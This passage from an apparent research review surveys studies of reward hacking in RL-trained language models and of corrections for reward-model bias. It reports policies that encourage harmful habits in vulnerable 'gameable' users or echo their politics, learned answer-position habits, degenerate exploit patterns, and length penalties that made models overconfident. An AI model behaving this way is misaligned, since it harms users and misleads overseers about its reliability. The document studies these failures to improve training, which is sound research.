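Safety training is another part of a policy's history. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three simulated settings. The reward was a language model's estimate of how satisfied the user would be. Half the users were "gameable", meaning that harmful or one-sided answers would please them. One of these users hoped to work as a model and wanted approval to take up smoking to stay thin. For each policy, they measured how much more it encouraged harm, or echoed the user's politics,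 with gameable users than with others, and took the largest gap during training.

| Setting | What the exploit is | Correlation of the gap with model size |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot | Encouraging a harmful habit | −0.84 |
| General advice | Encouraging a harmful first step | +0.81 |
| Political questions | Agreeing with the user's ideology | +0.72 |

Larger models were safer in the therapy setting and more exploitative in the other two. To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues gradually made the general-advice setting more like the therapy one. Casting the chatbot as a therapist removed the positive correlation between size and exploitation. The correlation came close to the therapy result only after they also explicitly stated the user's vulnerability and removed the differences in writing style that had marked users as seeking approval. They conclude that larger models respond better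 to explicit warnings but are better at noticing and exploiting subtle signs of what a user wants to hear.

The direct test of earlier training used the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B, which have no chat training, in the therapy setting only. Both became about as exploitative as the smallest chat models, whereas chat models of the same size showed little or no exploitation. So something in the chat training protected the chat models, most likely the safety training, though chat training also teaches a model to follow instructions. The correlation with size changed direction between settings, but no base models were tested in the other two settings, so it is unknown whether the effect of safety training would also reverse.

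Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that a model's initial answers don't reveal how susceptible it is. In the therapy setting, Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all started with a gap of zero, yet the 4-billion one later overtook the two smallest models. The researchers also sampled 100 answers from each starting model and found no significant correlation between the initial gaps and size, capability or sycophancy scores. Comparing each model's initial gap with its own final one would be a stronger test of whether defaults predict outcomes.

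A small sample can also miss rare behaviours. If a behaviour occurs in one answer in 200, a sample of 100 answers has a 61% chance of missing it, but it would appear about 15 times in the 3,000 answers of one of these training runs. If those answers earned high rewards, training could make the behaviour more common. The results are therefore stronger evidence against predicting harm from a few initial samples than against the covariance theorem, which concerns the policy's full distribution.

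A separate measure of default behaviour predicted exploitation better. In the general-advice setting, models that had been more sycophantic on an existing benchmark tended to become more exploitative (a correlation of 0.87). The correlation was 0.57 for political questions, which could be due to chance, and −0.31 for therapy. But general capability was an even better predictor in the advice setting (0.90), so sycophancy may not have been the cause.

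After the biased training, Mishra and colleagues trained each model for another 200 steps with the answers shuffled. The same reward thus trained two versions of each model, one that started out normal and one that started with a strong habit of choosing A. The habit nearly disappeared in some models but not in others. In Qwen2.5-3B, correct reasoning followed by a wrong choice fell from 66% of answers to 1%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it fell only from 43% to 25%, still well above the 11% for the version that never had the biased training.

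Some of the habit also survived outside mathematics. Two of the three retrained Qwen2.5-1.5B models still chose A about 84% of the time on 50 MMLU questions. On a question about choosing a career, the biased version picked earning money by killing people in 84% of samples when that was option A, and never when it was option B. Retraining reduced the 84% only to 70%, compared with 4% before any training. This is the direction the defaults predict, but the retraining was short, and more of it might have removed the remaining difference.

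In one experiment, policies with different defaults stayed different because training hardly affected the behaviour being measured. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, studied covert bias against speakers of African American English. They gave each model tweets in that dialect and tweets with the same meaning in Standard American English, then compared the probabilities it gave to words describing the writer. Llama 3 8B linked both very favourable and very unfavourable traits to African American English and neutral ones to the standard dialect. Mistral 7B had a clearly different pattern.

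The researchers trained both models with DPO on the same comparisons, which Anthropic had collected to make models more helpful and less harmful. Neither model's pattern changed much. On average, training changed the ratio between a trait's probabilities after the two dialects by about 19% in Llama and less than 5% in Mistral. Longer training, two other preference datasets, and RLOO with a separate reward model also left Llama's overall pattern in place. Biases the models showed when a prompt named a racial group were easier to change.

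These comparisons probably contained little that would reward or penalize a link between dialect and character, so the bias's persistence doesn't mean that a reward aimed at it would fail. Barnhart and colleagues translated the training data into African American English, which shifted the associations but preserved the general pattern. But exposing a model to a dialect is different from rewarding it for treating the dialect's speakers equally. A stronger reward can also overshoot. Llama 3 Instruct, which Meta had trained far more extensively, had a flatter pattern but linked most traits of every kind to Standard American English.

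The starting policy affected how much the associations changed. When Barnhart and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 100,000 sample answers before applying DPO, the average change from DPO fell from 19% to about 5%. They argue that fine-tuning makes a model's biases harder to change. The experiments trained only a small set of added weights, and the researchers warn that their training settings may explain some of the difference between Llama and Mistral.

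### Which comparisons change the default itself

The comparisons between Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma vary more than the model's default tendencies. Qwen3-4B was less wordy than Llama-3.2-3B before training, but the two also differed in pretraining data, size and abilities, any of which could have affected what each learned. The same applies to the correlations with size among the 11 chat models and to the contrast between Qwen and Llama under random rewards.

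Five comparisons come closer to varying the default. Four compare versions of the same model with different training histories: the pretraining checkpoints, the versions with and without chat training, the models retrained after learning to choose A, and Llama with and without fine-tuning before DPO. The fifth, the set of planted biases, compares one policy across different kinds of prompt. In all five, the starting point appears to have affected the outcome. But extra pretraining or chat training changes many habits at once, and the different kinds of prompt have different rubrics. None of these experiments set one behaviour to several rates in the same model and then trained every version with the same reward, so none isolates the quantity that the odds rule multiplies.

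## Whether correcting one bias creates another

A corrective bias is useful only if it affects just the behaviour that developers want to change. The calculations so far have mostly treated one behaviour at a time, but every answer has a length, a tone and a level of confidence. A penalty on length, for example, may lead a policy to drop caveats and so sound more confident. *Reward Bias Substitution* studies how often corrections have such side effects and whether developers can detect them.

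### How a penalty on length changes confidence

By the covariance rule, the average of any feature changes with pressure at a rate equal to that feature's covariance with the reward. Suppose that length and stated confidence follow a joint normal distribution among the starting policy's answers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that their correlation is ρ. Training on a linear reward moves the averages of such a distribution but leaves its correlations alone, so the effect is easy to calculate. If developers subtract a points of reward for each standard deviation of length, the penalty causes these changes:

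change in length = −βa

change in confidence = −βaρ

If longer answers hedge more, ρ is negative. With ρ = −0.5, a = 1 and β = 1, answers become one standard deviation shorter and half a standard deviation more confident.

The second formula doesn't include the reward model's own preference for confidence. In this simple case, the penalty raises confidence only because the policy's shorter answers are also its more confident ones. A reward model that scores confident answers higher would raise confidence further, but by the same amount with or without the penalty.

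A second penalty, on confidence, can cancel the side effect, but it can also worsen side effects that developers don't measure. Shortening answers by one standard deviation while holding confidence steady requires penalties of 1.33 on length and 0.67 on confidence. Suppose that longer answers tend to be better, with a correlation of 0.3 between length and quality, and that confidence is uncorrelated with quality. The length penalty alone then lowers quality by 0.3 standard deviations, while the pair lowers it by 0.4 because its length penalty is larger.

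### Success, substitution and overcorrection

*Reward Bias Substitution* classifies a correction by comparing two policies trained from the same start, one with the original reward and one with the corrected reward. The classification depends on whether the true reward rose and whether the correction changed any other spurious feature. A feature is spurious if it doesn't affect the true reward when the other features are held fixed.

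A correction succeeds if the true reward rises and no other spurious feature changes. It is a bias substitution if another spurious feature changes and the true reward falls or stays the same. It is an overcorrection if the true reward falls and no other spurious feature changes, either because the correction was too strong or because the targeted feature was partly useful. Overcorrection in this sense covers more than overshooting the target share of a single behaviour. In mixed cases, the true reward rises but another spurious feature also changes.

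### Why a fixed set of test answers cannot tell them apart

The central theorem in *Reward Bias Substitution* is that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish these outcomes. The proof uses four starting policies that differ only in how the features of their answers are correlated. The table adapts this proof to length and confidence. In every row, β is 1 and the reward model gives one point per standard deviation of length, confidence and quality. The correction removes the points for length. The true reward depends only on quality.

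| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the test answers are the same in all four rows, so every score based on them is the same too, including ranking accuracy, win rates and even the correlation with the true reward. Adding test answers or tracking more features doesn't help, because the outcome depends on a starting policy that the test never samples. This is a serious problem for the view that developers can find and fix a reward model's biases without considering the policy.

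However, if the test answers come from the starting policy and developers know β, they can use the covariance theorem to estimate what both trained policies will do. These estimates are unreliable when training favours answers that the starting policy rarely gives.

The more direct method is to train both policies, or approximate them with best-of-N, and measure the true reward and several features on each policy's own answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that this distinguishes the outcomes, though this follows almost immediately from how the paper defines them. In practice, developers need a measure of true reward that doesn't share the reward model's errors. They also learn nothing about features they didn't measure, and an average can stay constant while the individual answers change.

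### A length penalty that produced overconfidence

To test for substitution in real training, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO at a pressure of 50, using the Skywork-Llama-8B reward model and general chat prompts. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer, with four runs for each penalty. They then asked the trained policies trivia questions and how likely each of their answers was to be correct.

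| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length of chat answers (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence on trivia | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objected | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

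The larger penalty shortened answers as intended, with no noticeable drop in multiple-choice accuracy. But trivia accuracy fell by 15 points while stated confidence rose by 4. The chance that a correct answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one also fell, from 72% to 65%, so confidence became a worse guide to correctness. Training without the penalty caused none of these problems, so the penalty was responsible. Sycophancy didn't change significantly.

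The researchers classify the result as a harmful substitution of confidence for length. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, mostly because accuracy fell, so the result looks at least partly like an overcorrection that removed something useful. The researchers expect that the reward model's preference for confident answers contributed, but they didn't test this directly.

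There was also little length bias to correct, since training without a penalty lengthened answers by only 12 tokens. The 4-point penalty roughly cancelled this growth. Trivia accuracy fell as well, which could be due to chance, although the researchers suspect that four runs were too few to detect a real effect. The clear damage came when the penalty made answers much shorter than they were before training. The experiment is therefore better evidence against forcing a policy far from its default than against cancelling a bias, and it covers only one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts.

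*Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reports a similar loss from a penalty on long reasoning. Reinforcement learning had raised a model's accuracy on CL-bench, the paper's main benchmark, from 22.8% to 24.6%, but it also made the model's reasoning and answers much longer and its hallucinations somewhat more common. The researchers then added a penalty that began at 8,000 tokens of reasoning and removed the whole reward at 16,000. Reasoning shrank to an average of about 4,000 tokens, half the penalty's starting point, and accuracy fell to 20.9%, lower than before reinforcement learning.

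### Published corrections under best-of-N

*Reward Bias Substitution* also re-tests two published corrections for length bias on five reward models. Each reward model chose the best of 64 answers that a small Llama model wrote for each prompt.

The first correction fits a curve to scores as a function of length, then subtracts it from the scores. Over all answers to a set of general requests, it cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt, and among those the average correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. For one reward model, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, it went from +0.088 to −0.228, so a mild preference for long answers became a stronger preference for short ones. The correlation over all answers was misleading because some prompts call for longer answers than others, and differences between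 prompts don't affect which answer best-of-N picks.

The second correction, by Fein and colleagues, removes the wordiness direction from a reward model's activations. It brought the correlation among answers to the same prompt closer to zero in all five reward models. For four of them, answers chosen with the correction beat those chosen without it 51.5% to 54.4% of the time, after adjusting for length. For the fifth, AllenAI-Llama-8B, they won only 46.2% of the time. The same correction can thus improve the choice of answers with one reward model and worsen it with another, even when the candidate answers are the same.

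These results are modest, and best-of-N only roughly approximates training. But they fit the researchers' survey of 30 published works on correcting reward biases. None of the 30 measured enough to establish that its correction succeeded. Five showed a lower true reward in at least one setting, including these two corrections in the new tests. Twelve others reported better policies but didn't track enough other features to rule out the substitution of one bias for another.

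### New exploits after retraining the reward model

Retraining a reward model against its known exploits can also look successful on fixed tests. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs of answers, identified six likely exploits and used them to fine-tune three reward models. The fine-tuned models did better on benchmarks of known biases, but such benchmarks can't show what new exploits a policy would learn if it were trained with these models.

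Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* by training policies. In their main experiments, they trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model as a mental health counsellor and as a story writer. The counselling reward model had learned from psychologists' preferences. When they trained with the reward model alone, the reward score kept rising while quality on an outside benchmark rose and then fell. About 60% of counselling replies eventually started with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

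The Dynalize method adds penalties during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent answers with their scores, looking for undesirable patterns that training is about to reinforce. It can add one penalty each time, if the pattern appears in answers to at least two prompts. A smaller model then checks every new answer against the current list and subtracts 0.5 from the reward for each match. The method drops a penalty when none of the sampled answers match it any more.

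The list of penalties therefore changes as the policy changes. In the counselling run, replies starting with "Okay" at first became more common, just as they had without penalties, then declined after a penalty for them was added. Late in training, the average benchmark score for counselling was 3.84 with the penalties and 3.39 without them, and for stories it was 60.8 with them and 56.0 without. The best score during training was also higher with the penalties in both tasks.

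Baldo and colleagues then tried to repair the reward model using the 20 patterns found in the counselling run. They paired high-scoring replies that showed none of the patterns with replies to the same prompts that showed at least one, and added about 15,000 of these pairs to the original set of about 30,000 comparisons. The retrained reward model was 78.6% accurate on test comparisons, compared with 78.5% before. When they trained a new policy with it, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. The running penalties found in this new run mostly targeted different patterns from the first 20.

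This is good evidence that repairing known exploits doesn't make a reward model safe to optimize, but weaker evidence that the repair *created* the new exploits. The original reward model might have rewarded the same patterns, which went unnoticed because easier exploits were available. Scoring the new patterns with both reward models would help distinguish these explanations. Results are also likely to vary somewhat between runs, since a language model finds the patterns from small samples.

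Dynalize can act only after a pattern has appeared, and checking every answer makes training more expensive. It adjusts which behaviours it penalizes, but not how strongly it penalizes them. Baldo and colleagues note that starting one reply with "Okay" is harmless and becomes a problem only when most replies do it, so the target share is above zero, and a fixed penalty could push the share below that target. Scaling each penalty to how common the behaviour currently is would come closer to a complementary bias.

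### What pairing opposite biases would require

If a developer chooses a reward model because its bias on one behaviour opposes the policy's, training also exposes the policy to all the reward model's other biases. For example, the Llama-based reward model in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* discouraged two policies from inventing details, but it also discouraged them from answering real questions. The developer could instead add an explicit penalty for the one behaviour. This is easier to adjust and remove, but it needs a reliable detector and can still change features that are correlated with the behaviour.

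Before training, developers would need several scored answers to each prompt from the starting policy. They can use these to measure the targeted behaviour's default rate, its reward gap, and its correlation with quality and other features among answers to the same prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and comparing the spread of the scores before and after the correction, because a change in spread also changes the effective pressure.

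During training, developers would need to repeat these measurements on new answers, since the correlations can change as the policy does. They would also need to look for patterns that weren't on the original list, as Dynalize does. They have reason to search the model's private reasoning too. In Baldo and colleagues' story-writing run without penalties, the share of reasoning texts that named the Reddit forum behind the prompts rose from 1% to 59%, even though the reward model didn't score reasoning.

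After training, the most informative comparison is with a policy trained without the correction. In the length experiment, the zero-penalty runs ruled out reinforcement learning itself as the cause of the lower accuracy. If the true reward has fallen, *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends retraining with weaker versions of the correction. If one of them does better than no correction, the original was too strong. If none does, the correction probably removed something useful. The paper also recommends testing with at least two starting policies of different origins, since a correction that works for one may fail for another.

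### When a correction can stay narrow

Defenders of opposite biases can reply that side effects depend on correlations, which may be weak. In the simple model, shortening answers by one standard deviation raises confidence by half a standard deviation if the correlation is −0.5, by a tenth if it is −0.1, and not at all if it is zero. The relevant correlation is the one among the policy's own answers to each prompt, so a strong correlation in other text is no reason to reject a correction.

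Whether a length penalty increases sycophancy may depend on how sycophancy is measured. *Reward Bias Substitution* analysed 14,375 replies by eight language models to Reddit users whom other users had judged to be at fault. Replies that endorsed the user's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after allowing for differences between models and posts. But the models also gave separate verdicts on who was at fault, and siding with the user in these verdicts had no reliable association with reply length. A length penalty might therefore encourage models to endorse users' behaviour without making their verdicts more favourable to users.

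Weak correlations can still add up. If length has a correlation of 0.1 with each of 25 features that are unrelated to one another, shortening answers by one standard deviation moves each feature by a tenth of a standard deviation. Their combined movement is half a standard deviation, but a developer who checked only one feature might dismiss its change as noise.

Developers can also limit where a correction applies. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes a length penalty for tasks with pass-or-fail outcomes. For prompts that the policy solves often enough, the penalty sets a reference length based on the successful attempts, then deducts reward only from successes that exceed it by more than a set tolerance. The deduction is capped, and prompts with too few successes keep their original rewards. If the cap is smaller than the reward for success, a long success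 always scores higher than a short failure. The report finds that this penalty slows the growth in length and improves generalization. But the method needs a reliable test of success, which developers often lack for the open-ended tasks where they rely on learned reward models.
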